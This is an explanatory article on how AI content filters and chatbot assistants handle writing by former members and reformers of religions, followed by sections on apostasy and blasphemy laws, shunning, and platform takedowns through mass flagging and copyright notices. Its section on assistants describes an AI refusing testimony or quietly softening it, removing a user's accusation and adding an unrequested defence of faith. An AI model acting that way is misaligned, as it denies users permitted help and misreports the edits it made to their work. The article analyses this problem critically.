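# Former Members and Insider Critics of Religions in AI Moderation

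## Who are these critics, and how do AI systems judge what they write?

People who have left a religion often write about it more harshly than outsiders would, and so do some who stay and want it changed. The term "insider critic" covers anyone who criticises a religion from experience of belonging to it. Those who stay and press for change are called reformers. The neutral term for someone who has left is "former member". The older word, "apostate", implies betrayal and is still used in religious doctrine, in the laws of some countries and in scholarship.

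Two kinds of AI system can now affect whether these writers reach their readers. Online platforms run automated filters, which score text against a content policy and trigger its removal, blocking or review. Writers also seek help from assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT that developers train to refuse certain requests. Companies use filters and refusal training partly to limit hatred of religious groups, but an angry account of a religious upbringing can share much of its vocabulary with an attack on the religion's followers.

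### Critics who left and critics who stayed

Ayaan Hirsi Ali grew up Muslim in Somalia, Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia and Kenya. In her memoir *Infidel* (2007), she describes undergoing genital cutting as a small girl, fleeing a marriage her father had arranged, and losing her faith after moving to the Netherlands, where she became a member of parliament. She writes to change public opinion and policy, and she has often blamed the religion itself rather than one reading of it. When the magazine Reason asked her in 2007 whether she wanted to defeat only radical Islam, she said she meant Islam as a whole. By 2015, in *Heretic*, she was arguing for reforming Islam. Death threats had already forced her to live with bodyguards by 2004, when a man murdered Theo van Gogh, the director of a film she had written, and left on his body a letter threatening her.

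Jeremy Runnells' *Letter to a CES Director* (2013), by contrast, contains little about his own life. Addressed to an official in the education system of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, it goes through his objections one by one, on subjects such as how Joseph Smith, the church's founder, produced the Book of Mormon, why Smith's accounts of his first vision differ, and what the church had taught about polygamy. Defenders of the church answered with long rebuttals, and Runnells resigned his membership in 2016 while facing church discipline.

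Jenna Miscavige Hill, a niece of Scientology leader David Miscavige, relies almost entirely on her own experience in *Beyond Belief* (2013). She describes a childhood of manual labour, long separations from her parents and a contract, signed as a young girl, that bound her to serve for a billion years. She mostly criticises how the organisation and its leaders treat children. The Church of Scientology disputes such accounts. Amber Scorah's quieter memoir, *Leaving the Witness* (2019), describes how she went to Shanghai to preach in secret as a Jehovah's Witness, came to doubt what she was preaching, and lost nearly everyone she knew when she left, because Witnesses are expected to cut off those who leave.

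Amina Wadud is an American scholar of Islam who never left the religion. In *Qur'an and Woman* (1992), she argued that centuries of male interpretation, not the Qur'an, had put women below men. In 2005 she led men and women together in Friday prayer in New York, which many Muslims regarded as forbidden. She writes as a believer for other believers, but a reader who didn't know she was the author could mistake a passage in which she rejects the literal application of a verse for hostility.

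Human judges make that mistake too. In 2016 the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that monitors hate groups, published a guide to "anti-Muslim extremists" that listed both Hirsi Ali and Maajid Nawaz, a Briton who had left an Islamist movement but remained a Muslim and campaigned against extremism. Two years later the organisation apologised to Nawaz, but not to Hirsi Ali, and agreed to pay $3.375 million to him and the think tank he had co-founded. The organisation's researchers knew the names and careers of the people they listed, which is much more information than most filters have.

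### What they ask of AI

A former member may ask an AI assistant for help with testimony, a first-hand account of life in a religion or of leaving it. They might start with a page of notes, written in a second language, about events they have never told anyone about. Other requests involve no personal story, such as those for the best case against a doctrine or a reply to a missionary. Reformers also ask for arguments, but they are more likely to want ones based on scripture.

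Even when a user has already written a post and only wants it shorter or clearer, the AI system has to decide what to do with a sentence such as "they are all liars". It can leave the sentence in, cut it, or ask who "they" are, and each choice affects what the user publishes.

Advice on leaving covers how to tell a spouse, whether to resign formally, and what to do about money or housing if the family breaks off contact. An assistant can go wrong here by assuming too much about what the user wants. Researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all religious universities, examined how language models bring religion into answers about grief, marriage, ethics and similar matters. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), they concluded that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. For a person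 planning to leave, a suggestion to talk to a clergyman could be useful or dangerous, depending on the clergyman.

Requests for help getting a post past a platform's filter are the hardest to interpret. A former member may ask an assistant to reword testimony that the platform has removed twice, and someone who wants to disguise abuse asks for the same thing in nearly the same words. The rewording has probably improved the post if it makes clear that the post is about one congregation's elders and not everyone in the religion, but it has only hidden the abuse if it replaces a slur with a code word.

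These are ordinary uses of AI. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reported that writing still made up about a fifth of requests to ChatGPT, and that practical advice now led with 28.1%. Many requests also concern religion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated that the chatbot received about 70 million religion-related requests a week between September 2025 and September 2026. According to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026), about 45% of these concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. That is roughly 31 million requests a week about Islam and 24 million about Christianity.

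It is unknown how many of these requests were critical. OpenAI sorted them by subject, and The Christian Post lists three subjects: the study of religious texts (22 million a week), religious practices and holidays (16 million), and beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance (a similar number). There is no category for criticism or for leaving a religion. A critic's request could fall under any of the three, since a person collecting verses to argue against is also studying a religious text. The religion a request is about also doesn't reveal the religion of the person asking. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* noted that some users may be learning about faiths other than their own. If one request in a thousand came from an insider critic, that would be 70,000 a week, but this fraction is an illustration, not an estimate.

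The count is also vague about small religions. The five percentages add up to 86%, and it is unclear where Scientology would fall, or whether OpenAI counts Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses as Christians. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, raised the same problem about modern Pagans, asking how the company recognises requests about their practices.

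### Filters and assistants

When a user submits a post, a filtering model scores it for categories such as hate or harassment, and the platform compares the scores with thresholds it has chosen. If a score is above the threshold, the platform may delete the post, block it before anyone sees it or send it to a human moderator. The model usually has no information about the author beyond the post itself. A good model may give some weight to a statement like "I was one of them for thirty years", but a bad-faith writer can make the same claim. A false positive occurs when a filter marks permitted text as a violation. A platform can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but this lets more real abuse through.

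An assistant decides earlier, often before any text exists. A user can explain in the conversation that she grew up in the religion, that the post is for a support group, or that the man she describes is her father. The assistant can ask her questions but cannot check her answers. Its response depends heavily on post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model responds, including what it declines to write.

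An AI assistant can fail these critics in two ways. It can refuse a request outright, or it can give a softened answer that evades the request, dilutes it or argues against it. Some studies call these hard and soft moderation. Suppose a former Jehovah's Witness asks for a first-person essay on how shunning, the practice of cutting off those who leave, damaged her family. A softened answer might change "my parents stopped speaking to me because their religion told them to" to a line about how families sometimes grow apart over differences in belief. It might also add an unrequested closing paragraph on the comfort many people find in faith.

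A softened answer may do more harm to testimony than a refusal, because it is easier to miss. A user who meets a refusal knows about it and can rephrase or try another assistant, but a user writing in a second language may not notice that the assistant has removed the accusation from her essay. Not every change to a draft is a softened answer, though. An assistant that asks "this paragraph accuses all Witnesses, do you mean your congregation?" leaves the decision with the writer, as a competent editor would.

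OpenAI's stated principle doesn't settle this problem. The Christian Post and Christian Today both quoted the company's researchers as writing that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". An assistant can write a one-sided essay against a doctrine without ruling on whether the doctrine is true, just as it can write a sermon without endorsing it. If it would write the sermon, neutrality gives it no reason to refuse the essay, though it does give it a reason not to add an unrequested defence of the religion to the critic's text.

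The two systems can also act on the same piece of writing. An assistant may help with a testimony that a platform's filter later removes, and a post that the filter would have allowed may never be written because an assistant declined to draft it. Platforms often let users appeal a removal, but when an assistant gives an unhelpful reply, there is usually no recorded decision to appeal.

### What exactly is under attack?

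Both systems rely on some form of protected characteristic, a trait such as religion or ethnicity that a law or policy forbids using as a basis for attacks or discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists "religion or belief" as a protected characteristic and includes a lack of religion, so a person who has left Islam for atheism is protected just as a Muslim is. The wording differs between laws and between companies, but the protection generally applies to people rather than to ideas or organisations.

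It therefore matters which of four targets a critic attacks: a doctrine ("the Book of Mormon is not ancient history"), an institution ("the church hid its finances from us"), a leader ("he knew about the abuse and protected the abuser") or the believers themselves ("you can't trust a Scientologist"). Only the last condemns people for belonging to a religion, though the claim about the leader could be false and defamatory and the claim about finances could be unfair.

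In practice, attacks on a religion can be hard to separate from attacks on its members. Many believers experience contempt for their scripture or prophet as contempt for them, and they may have good reason to if they face it daily from people who want them out of the country. A hostile writer can say "Islam" throughout and mean Muslims. Some religious groups, including Jews, are also ethnic groups. Critics reply that if an insult to a doctrine counts as an insult to everyone who holds it, no one can reject a religion in strong terms, as many former members set out to do. Both points are sound, so a list of forbidden phrases will not settle whether a post attacks a religion or its members.

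Testimony makes things harder still, since it follows events and events do not arrive sorted by target. Consider an invented paragraph by a former Jehovah's Witness:

> The elders told my mother to stop speaking to me. They say the Bible tells them to do it, and the organisation prints articles praising families who go through with it. Every one of those people went along. They are heartless and I'm glad I got out.

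The writer mentions leaders (the elders), a doctrine (the teaching about the Bible), an institution (the organisation) and believers ("every one of those people"). They appear within a few lines of each other because all four had a part in what happened to her. The last sentence is the most likely to cause trouble. In context, "they" means the members of one congregation who stopped speaking to her, but on its own it could mean every Jehovah's Witness alive. She may not have decided which she meant, and on a bad day she may mean all of them.

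A reader who knows her would probably forgive the sentence. A Witness child whose classmates pass the paragraph around might be hurt by it whatever she intended, and someone who had never been a Witness could copy it to stir up contempt for Witness neighbours. The question is therefore when a filter's removal or an assistant's refusal protects believers from hatred, and when it suppresses dissent by people who know the religion from the inside.

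## What risks do former members face, and what risks do believers face?

In some countries, former members risk prison or execution for leaving a religion or writing about it. Elsewhere, the state usually leaves them alone, and the penalties come from relatives, congregations and employers. Believers face danger from hostile strangers and from governments, and many are at risk under the same laws as former members.

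### Apostasy and blasphemy laws

Apostasy laws punish people for leaving a religion. Blasphemy laws punish contempt for God or for people and things that others hold sacred. A former member who publishes criticism of the religion can break both.

The newest worldwide count comes from the 2025 edition of the Freedom of Thought Report, published annually by Humanists International, a federation of humanist and atheist groups. It found that people could be imprisoned for blasphemy in 65 countries and sentenced to death for apostasy or blasphemy in 12, according to Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026). In the preface to the 2024 edition, Andrew Copson had listed seven countries with the death penalty, but he counted only blasphemy. He counted 89 countries with any blasphemy law, including 19 that impose only fines or other administrative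 penalties.

Counts of apostasy laws vary because researchers define them differently. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found apostasy laws in 22 of 198 countries and territories, none of them in Europe or the Americas. Pew counted restrictions on conversion as well as penalties for leaving a religion, whether or not anyone enforced them. The *Anti-Conversion Laws Compendium* (2023) from the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body, found apostasy laws in only seven countries: Brunei, Iraq, Jordan, Mauritania, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. It left out countries where researchers could not find the text of the law, including Afghanistan, so Afghanistan's absence from the list does not mean that former Muslims are safe there.

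Enforcement is much patchier than the lists suggest. USCIRF (2020) looked for blasphemy cases between 2014 and 2018 and found 732 in 41 countries, though 84 countries had such laws. Pakistan, Iran, Russia, India, Egypt and Indonesia had the most cases. The state enforced a criminal law in 674 of them, and 78 of those also involved mobs, threats or violence. In the other 58, people threatened or attacked someone over alleged blasphemy and the state did not enforce the law. Repealing these laws would therefore not remove all the danger, though USCIRF argues that they embolden mobs.

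Executions are rarer than death sentences. According to Iran Human Rights, Iran executed two men, Yousef Mehrad and Sadrollah Fazeli Zare, for blasphemy in 2023, its first such executions in nine years. They had helped run Telegram channels, including one called "Critique of Superstition and Religion". DW's *Iran executes 2 over blasphemy charges* (2023) reported that the judiciary accused them of promoting atheism. The charges against Fazeli Zare included apostasy, according to Hands Off Cain's *IRAN* (2023), although Iran is not among USCIRF's seven countries. Pakistan had never executed anyone for blasphemy when Pew published its analysis, but its courts had sentenced at least 17 people to death for it in 2019 alone. *Social Media Blasphemy* (Zulqernain, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a Pakistani anti-terrorism court sentenced Muhammad Ibtisam Mustafa to death over Facebook posts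 about the Prophet Muhammad, eight years after the case began.

Civil courts can also punish people for leaving a religion. According to USCIRF's *Legislation Factsheet* (2018), a person ruled an apostate can lose an inheritance, a job, a marriage or custody of children. These penalties attract less attention than death sentences, but a parent who expects to lose her children has a strong reason to keep quiet.

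### A convert on trial in Egypt

Egypt has no law against apostasy, as Gateway News' *Trial opens in Egypt for Christian charged with ‘challenging Islam’* noted, yet a man who left Islam is on trial there and may face execution. According to Amnesty International's *Tortured Convert on Trial for His Religious Beliefs* (2026), Said Abdelrazek converted to Christianity in 2016 and fled to Russia two years later to escape the Egyptian police. Russia deported him to Egypt in July 2024, reportedly after convicting him under a law meant to protect believers' feelings, for sharing content considered offensive to Muslims.

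Egyptian security officers seized him at the airport and held him in secret for ten days. According to sources Amnesty does not name, the officers tortured him, in part by trying to remove his Christian tattoos, and pressed him to reconsider his conversion. Security forces arrested him again in July 2025, after he looked for a legal way to change the religion on his identity documents. Prosecutors accused him of leading and financing an illegal group, showing "contempt" for God, and publishing content harmful to Islam.

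In May 2026 Amnesty put the maximum penalty at life in prison. By November his lawyers said that prosecutors were seeking either execution or 25 years in prison, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Egyptian prosecutors seek death penalty for Christian convert*. The newspaper linked the possible death penalty to an accusation that he had joined a banned terrorist organisation, which his lawyers say does not exist. The court adjourned until 8 December 2026 to hear the defence.

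The two accounts of his life conflict. The Jerusalem Post reported that he was arrested in 2023 for allegedly posting videos of the desecration of the Quran and served a year in prison before going to Russia. Amnesty says he left Egypt in 2018 and does not mention the prison sentence. If the newspaper is right, Muslims may have found some of what he posted deeply insulting, but that would not justify torture or a death sentence.

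His case is part of a wider campaign. Amnesty International's *Egypt* (2026) counted at least 29 arrests over online religious expression in under six months. Some of those arrested had only belonged to social media groups that discussed atheism or criticised mainstream beliefs. Agents blindfolded detainees and asked them whether they prayed. *52 detained over religious beliefs since start of 2025, EIPR says* (Napolion, 2026) reported that the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights had counted at least 52 people arrested or prosecuted since the start of 2025.

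### Family, congregation and work

After Mubarak Bala, a Nigerian who had left Islam, told his relatives he was an atheist, they had him committed to a psychiatric ward in 2014. In a foreword quoted by Humanists International (2026), Bala wrote that a court in Kano charged him in 2021 over "blasphemous" posts and gave him a long prison sentence less than a year later. He is now free after an international campaign.

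Many non-religious people never tell their families about their views. Copson wrote that a main reason they hid them was fear of violence and ostracism from relatives or the wider community. Over four years, Humanists International had received more than 700 requests for help from non-religious people, and 62% of them cited blasphemy allegations as a primary concern. That percentage covers only people who knew of the organisation and dared to write to it, so it can't be generalised to all non-religious people.

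Simon Cottee, a criminologist, interviewed 35 former Muslims in Britain and Canada for *The Apostates* (2015), and found many of them through the online forum of the Council of Ex-Muslims of Britain. They talked mostly about secrecy, guilt and the fear of losing their families, and less about physical violence. Hari Parekh and Vincent Egan studied violence directly in *Apostates as a Hidden Population of Abuse Victims* (2021), a survey of 228 people who had left a religion. Respondents from Muslim families reported more assaults than those from Christian families.

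Islam has no central body that can rule for all Muslims on how to treat those who leave. Classical jurists generally prescribed death for apostasy, and some states still draw on their rulings. Many modern scholars reject any worldly punishment, often citing the Qur'anic verse that there is no compulsion in religion. Morocco's highest religious council endorsed the death penalty for apostasy but reversed its position in 2017, arguing that the early rulings concerned political treason.

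Jehovah's Witnesses have a central policy on shunning. They shun people whom elders remove for serious wrongdoing and people who formally resign, but their website says they do not shun baptised members who simply drift away. The organisation says that marriage and normal family affection continue when a shunned person lives with Witness relatives, but its literature has told members to keep contact with shunned relatives outside the household to a minimum. In 2024 it relaxed the rules to let members briefly greet a removed person or invite them to a meeting, unless it regards that person as an apostate. A former Witness who publishes criticism may therefore face stricter shunning than one removed over an affair.

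For *Grieving the Living* (2022), Heather Ransom, Rebecca Monk and Derek Heim interviewed a small number of former Jehovah's Witnesses in depth. Participants experienced shunning as a kind of social death and mourned parents and friends who were still alive. Such interviews can show how shunning hurts, but not how often families follow the policy strictly. Memoirs suggest that some relatives quietly ignore it.

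The Church of Scientology calls its equivalent "disconnection". The church describes it as a member's free decision to end contact with someone whose hostility to Scientology is blocking the member's spiritual progress. Former members say that anyone who refused to disconnect from a declared enemy of the church risked the same treatment. Scientology's published code of ethics lists public statements against Scientology among its most serious offences, so a critic can lose contact with relatives for speaking publicly as well as for leaving. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs, journalism and lawsuits, and there is little survey research.

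The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints does not tell its members to cut off those who leave. Its handbook lets people who have lost their membership attend public services, and in 2013 Dieter Uchtdorf, then one of its three most senior leaders, told members not to assume that people left because they were offended, lazy or sinful. Leaving can still strain families. Latter-day Saints believe that a marriage performed in a temple can last for eternity, so a wife may fear that her husband's loss of faith endangers their life together after death. A parent who has left can't watch a child marry in a temple, because only members in good standing may enter. Leaving can also harm a person's work or studies. Brigham Young University, which the church owns, has long withdrawn good standing from Latter-day Saint students who formally resign their membership.

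Surveys of former Latter-day Saints get different results depending on how they recruit respondents. In 2011, John Dehlin, who hosts the podcast Mormon Stories, and his colleagues gathered more than 3,000 responses from people who had lost their belief, largely through podcasts, blogs and online groups. Most said that studying church history was a major reason. Jana Riess and Benjamin Knoll instead used a commercial survey panel for their Next Mormons Survey (2016), which reached 540 former members. About 38% of them cited a conflict between the church's values and their own, which was the most common reason. The results differ partly because people who listen to podcasts about church history are more likely to have left over what they learned about it.

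The same problem affects research on harm. A sample from a support forum will tend to overstate how often families reject former members, since people whose parents didn't mind have little reason to join. It can also miss the people in the worst position, who may not dare to answer a questionnaire. So none of these studies can measure what share of former members suffer violence or lose their families, but they do show that both happen, including in countries where leaving a religion is legal.

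### Does the law protect leaving?

International human rights law protects both believers and people who leave a religion. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in its General Comment 22 (1993) that the covenant's guarantee of religious freedom covers "theistic, non-theistic and atheistic beliefs" and the right to profess none. People may also replace their religion with another or with atheism. States may not use physical force or criminal penalties to make people keep or abandon a belief, or restrict their access to education, medical care or employment for that purpose. The committee's interpretation is authoritative, but the committee cannot enforce it. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan have ratified the covenant, while Saudi Arabia has not.

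National equality laws reach further into private life. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer may not dismiss someone for becoming an atheist, and a landlord may not refuse them a flat for that reason. This applies even when both people share a religion, so a Muslim manager may not punish a Muslim employee for holding different Muslim beliefs. But the act covers areas such as work, housing, education and services. It does not prevent a mother from cutting off contact with her child, and it lets religious organisations restrict their own membership.

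Courts have mostly declined to penalise shunning. In 1987 a US appeals court rejected a claim by Janice Paul, a former Jehovah's Witness whose friends had cut her off, ruling that the Constitution protected the practice. In 2012 the same court ruled against Marc and Claire Headley, who had accused Scientology of forced labour, and accepted that a church may warn members that they could lose contact with relatives who stay if they leave. In Belgium a criminal court convicted the Witnesses' organisation in 2021 of inciting discrimination against former members, but an appeal court overturned the verdict the next year. Courts have good reasons for this restraint, since they can hardly order people to be friends, but it leaves former members with no legal remedy for what is often their greatest loss.

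### Believers at risk

The blasphemy laws that threaten former members are often used against people who never left their religion. In October 2026 Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of Qaiser Ayub, a Christian, over content on a website he says he shut down years earlier. In *Letter to the Editor*, Awan (2026), writing as a Muslim, asked for help for Ayub and noted that the court had acquitted Ayub's brother after more than a decade in prison. A Saudi court sentenced Anojan Sivarasa, a 24-year-old Sri Lankan worker, to death for a Facebook comment. Humanists UK's *Save Anojan Sivarasa!* (2026) described him as reportedly a Hindu. Egypt sentenced Augustinos Samaan, a Coptic Christian scholar, to five years of hard labour for videos defending Christianity, according to ADF International (2026), which supports his appeal.

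Governments can also use apostasy laws against Muslims who have not left Islam. USCIRF's 2018 factsheet reported that security officials in Sudan had arrested more than 150 Muslims for apostasy because they practised a form of Islam that the ruling party rejected. Sudan repealed its apostasy law in 2020, but the arrests show that such laws may endanger reformers as much as atheists.

Where Muslims are a minority, the danger to them often comes from strangers. Police in England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, recorded 3,199 religious hate crimes against Muslims in the year to March 2025, 19% more than in the previous year. The Home Office reported a peak in August 2024, when riots followed the murder of three girls in Southport and false rumours that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. A crowd attacked the town's mosque. The figures omit unreported crimes and don't show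 whether offenders had read anything by former Muslims.

Governments can also threaten small religions. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation as extremist in 2017, and the authorities have since prosecuted hundreds of Witnesses, many of them for meeting to pray and read the Bible. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that the ban violated their rights. Human Rights Without Frontiers' *2026 Annual Report of the United States Commission on International Religious Freedom* (2026) lists Russia among the 18 countries that USCIRF wants the US government to designate for the most serious violations of religious freedom. A Russian prosecutor who calls the organisation a dangerous cult could help to put an elderly believer in prison, whereas a former Witness in Norway who says the same thing is making a criticism.

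Former members have also harmed believers, in at least one case fatally. On 9 March 2023, a 35-year-old man who had left the Jehovah's Witnesses about a year and a half earlier opened fire at one of their halls in Hamburg. He killed six people and an unborn child, and then himself. Weeks earlier, an anonymous letter writer had warned the authorities that he was angry with religious people, particularly Witnesses, but officers who visited him found no grounds to take away his gun. Such violence is not typical of former members. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that about two-thirds of American adults raised as Witnesses no longer identified as such, so a very large number of people have left without attacking anyone.

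Believers also face violence from people who never belonged to their religion. In September 2025 a man drove his truck into a Latter-day Saint chapel in Michigan, shot at the congregation and set the building on fire, killing four people. He was not a former member, but the FBI said that hatred of the religion had motivated him. Latter-day Saints who worry about hostile speech are thinking of people like him, and a moderator who protects only ex-members' right to speak would be ignoring this danger.

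### Who is vulnerable, and to whom?

Former members face the most danger when they leave the dominant religion of a state that punishes dissent, especially if they publish under their own names. They have reason to fear the police in Egypt or Iran, and both the police and mobs in Pakistan. The largest documented threat of this kind is to people who leave Islam, but a former Muslim in Toronto with tolerant parents may face no threat at all.

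In countries where leaving is legal, risk depends more on whom a person relies on. A nineteen-year-old former Witness who lives with her parents and knows nobody outside the congregation has more to lose than a middle-aged one with a secular job and a spouse who left with him. The same is true of a Scientologist who has worked for the church since childhood, or a Latter-day Saint employed by a church university. Well-known former members with publishers and large audiences sometimes face the least risk, although fame can also bring danger, as it has for Hirsi Ali, who has had bodyguards.

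A former member of a minority religion can face both hostility toward that religion and threats for leaving it. Police in England and Wales record religious hate crime by the religion the offender appeared to target, whatever the victim believes. A woman who has left Islam may be abused by a stranger who assumes she is Muslim and threatened by her brothers because she no longer is. Online, she may need a platform to remove posts attacking her as a Muslim and posts threatening her as an apostate, while leaving up her own angry account of the religion she left.

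## How have online platforms treated these critics?

Platforms have taken down critics' writing after organised complaints from believers or copyright claims from religious organisations, and under their own rules against hatred. Most of the well-documented cases predate current AI models, and the people affected often couldn't find out whether a person or a program had made the decision.

### Mass flagging

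Mass flagging starts when a group of users agree to report the same page, post or account. Each user picks a reason from the platform's menu, such as hate speech, nudity or a false name. Unless the platform checks who sent the reports and when, it is hard to tell a coordinated campaign from spontaneous complaints. Software, a human moderator or both then check the page against the platform's rules, and the platform leaves it up, restricts it or removes it. To appeal, the owner asks the platform to review its decision.

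Jillian York, who writes about online censorship, described an early case in Global Voices' *Facebook Removes Moroccan Atheist Group and Its Founder* (2010). Kacem El Ghazzali had created a Facebook group calling for the separation of religion and education in Morocco. Facebook removed the group, and his personal account disappeared two days later. The group came back after several days and he opened a new profile, but Facebook did not reply to him or York. She wondered whether a government or a crowd of users had prompted the removal, and a reader commented that this was speculation.

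A month later, York heard from several people within a week about Facebook accounts that the company had removed. All the accounts were critical of Islam, and their owners included atheists, former Muslims and reformers. She also learned of an Arabic-language Facebook group called "Facebook pesticide", whose members aimed to identify and report atheists, particularly in Tunisia.

Facebook required real names, but many Arab activists used pseudonyms for safety, so their opponents could truthfully report them for breaking the rule. When Facebook deactivated the profile of Najat Kessler, an activist and friend of York's, she appealed by email and promptly received a reply asking for a scan of her government identification. A critic hiding from the authorities may well prefer losing her account to sending a company her identification. Sabina England, whose name York described as a very public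 pseudonym, wrote to Facebook many times and received no reply.

In February 2016 Facebook closed at least nine groups for Arab atheists and secularists, with more than 128,000 members in total, according to al-bab's *The cyber-jihad against atheists* (2016). Usama al-Binni of the Arab Atheist Network said some opponents tried to get groups closed by joining them and posting an album of about 30 photographs, which began with war damage in Syria and turned to pornography around the 23rd picture. They then reported the album, often before the administrators had seen it. Others reported the groups for hate speech without joining them.

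To protect a group from the planted albums, Facebook would have had to ask who posted the pornography and why the complaint arrived so quickly. A more accurate filter wouldn't have helped, because the pornography was real. The administrators' own defences didn't work well either. Binni's network kept a dormant backup group, but the attackers found it too, and when he changed its setting to "secret", almost all activity stopped.

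Facebook restored nearly all the groups within about a day of that report, but they immediately came under attack again, according to al-bab's *Facebook restores Arab atheist groups* (2016). One of the groups that administrators blamed for the attacks had 439,876 members, though it is unclear how many ever reported anything. In April Facebook removed more than six other Arabic-language atheist pages, according to The Christian Post's *Arab Atheists Decry Facebook Censorship on Posts Critical of Islam*.

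The best-known case, in May 2017, involved the Facebook pages of Ex-Muslims of North America, a support and advocacy organisation with 24,000 followers, and Atheist Republic, a community with 1.6 million followers founded by a former Muslim. In *Facebook Has Been Regularly Shutting Down Atheist and Ex-Muslim Groups*, Froliak (2017) reported that Facebook restricted both pages on a Monday, shut them down the next morning and restored them later that day after the groups appealed.

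Other accounts differ on the details. Ex-Muslims of North America's 2017 petition to Facebook described temporary blocks on both pages, imposed within minutes of each other, but said only that Atheist Republic's page was then shut down, restored and shut down again. Griffin's *Facebook repeatedly 'unpublishing' world's biggest atheist page, owners claim* (2017) reported that the owners counted at least three removals. The page returned and was still running in January 2021, when Facebook blocked it for users in India. Atheist Republic's *Facebook Complies With Indian Gov Targeting Canadian Atheist Activist* says the Indian government ordered the block.

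Facebook told the owners in 2017 only that they had violated its "community standards", without naming a standard or a post. Muhammad Syed, the president of Ex-Muslims of North America, blamed false reports coordinated by Muslim fundamentalists. The timing of the blocks and the existence of groups devoted to reporting atheists make his explanation plausible, but he had no access to the reports. Facebook had been more forthcoming the year before, when it took down the page of Black Lives Matter Minneapolis for several hours. A spokesperson called that removal an error and said that staff processed millions of reports a week, according to MPR News' *Black Lives Matter Mpls. Facebook page restored after removal* (2016).

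Griffin wrote that a large number of reports could remove a page without anyone looking at it. Facebook's representatives have maintained that multiple reports do not make removal automatic, according to Global Voices' *Killing speech softly*, but they gave few details of what happens instead.

Mass flagging could work even if Facebook is right, because persistent opponents need only one mistaken removal. If moderators wrongly removed a permitted page once in every hundred reviews, and a hundred reports led to a hundred separate reviews, the chance of at least one wrong removal would be about 63%. These numbers are only an illustration, and a platform can avoid the problem by combining duplicate reports into one review.

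In an open letter published as the Council of Ex-Muslims of Britain's *Petition to Facebook*, dozens of secular organisations asked for a "whitelist" of vulnerable groups, so that a trained employee would review any report against them. They also asked Facebook to penalise people who repeatedly filed false reports. A whitelist would help organisations Facebook had heard of, but not an unknown person writing about her family. Penalties would protect both, provided Facebook could tell a false report from a sincere one by a believer who felt insulted.

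Most of what is known about these removals comes from the removed groups themselves, and journalists have sometimes repeated their claims carelessly. Froliak listed ten other atheist groups that Facebook had supposedly shut down within a month. Nine of them have the same names and membership figures as the groups on al-bab's February 2016 list, so those entries were probably fifteen months old.

Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published totals for the hateful posts it removes and restores but doesn't separate out criticism of religion, let alone criticism by former members. Large groups can attract press attention and win their pages back, while a person with few followers may give up. But Sarah Haider, who co-founded Ex-Muslims of North America, called social media "an absolute boon" to organising former Muslims, according to the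 Middle East Forum's *How Social Media Crucially Helps and Hinders ex-Muslims*. She singled out Reddit for praise and was far more critical of Facebook.

### Copyright claims

Religious organisations own the copyright in many of the texts their critics want to quote. American law permits some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, under a rule called fair use. But under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998, a copyright owner can send a platform or search engine a notice that names the work and the address of the alleged copy. A company that promptly removes the material is protected from being sued over it, so it has little reason to investigate whether the copying was lawful.

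The user can appeal by sending a counter-notice. The company may then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the copyright owner goes to court. But the counter-notice must include the user's name and address, and the company passes a copy to the organisation that complained, so an anonymous critic who appeals can lose her anonymity.

In 1995 a Scientology organisation sued the internet provider Netcom and Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had posted church texts to an online discussion group. In his blog post *Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic*, the law professor Eric Goldman credits that case with establishing the model that became the DMCA's takedown procedure.

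In March 2002 two Scientology organisations asked Google, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to remove specific pages of xenu.net from its search results. The Norwegian website depicted the church as a greedy cult and published some of its internal documents. Google complied, explaining in an email quoted in LinuxSecurity's *Google bows to Scientology's DMCA request, yanks critics' site* that it would otherwise have faced a claim for infringement, "regardless of its merits". Robin Gross, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), said that Google had not needed to act immediately, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Google revives Scientology Web page*.

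Google also removed the site's home page but soon restored it and called the removal a mistake, according to Cultic Studies Review (2002). After the publicity, Google gave the complaint letters to Chilling Effects, a public archive of such demands, and explained on its own site how owners could get their links restored. Cultic Studies Review also reported the reply of Helena Kobrin, a lawyer for Scientology, who said the letters showed the church was only trying to protect its copyrights. The site had published church material, though its owner, Andreas Heldal-Lund, considered this fair use.

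Bowman (2002), in *Net archive silences Scientology critic*, described Heldal-Lund as a businessman and longtime critic of the church, not as a former member. His case shows how copyright notices can be used to remove criticism of a religion, but it does not show that Google treated former members differently from anyone else. Bowman also reported that the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, had removed its copies of Heldal-Lund's site. A notice to visitors attributed this to "the request of the site owner", but Heldal-Lund said he had made no such request.

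In 2017, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints made a copyright claim against MormonLeaks, a website run by a former member, over a leaked slide presentation about what draws people away from the church. The site took the slides down, then put them back after its lawyer argued that publishing them was fair use.

#### Watch Tower and its anonymous critics

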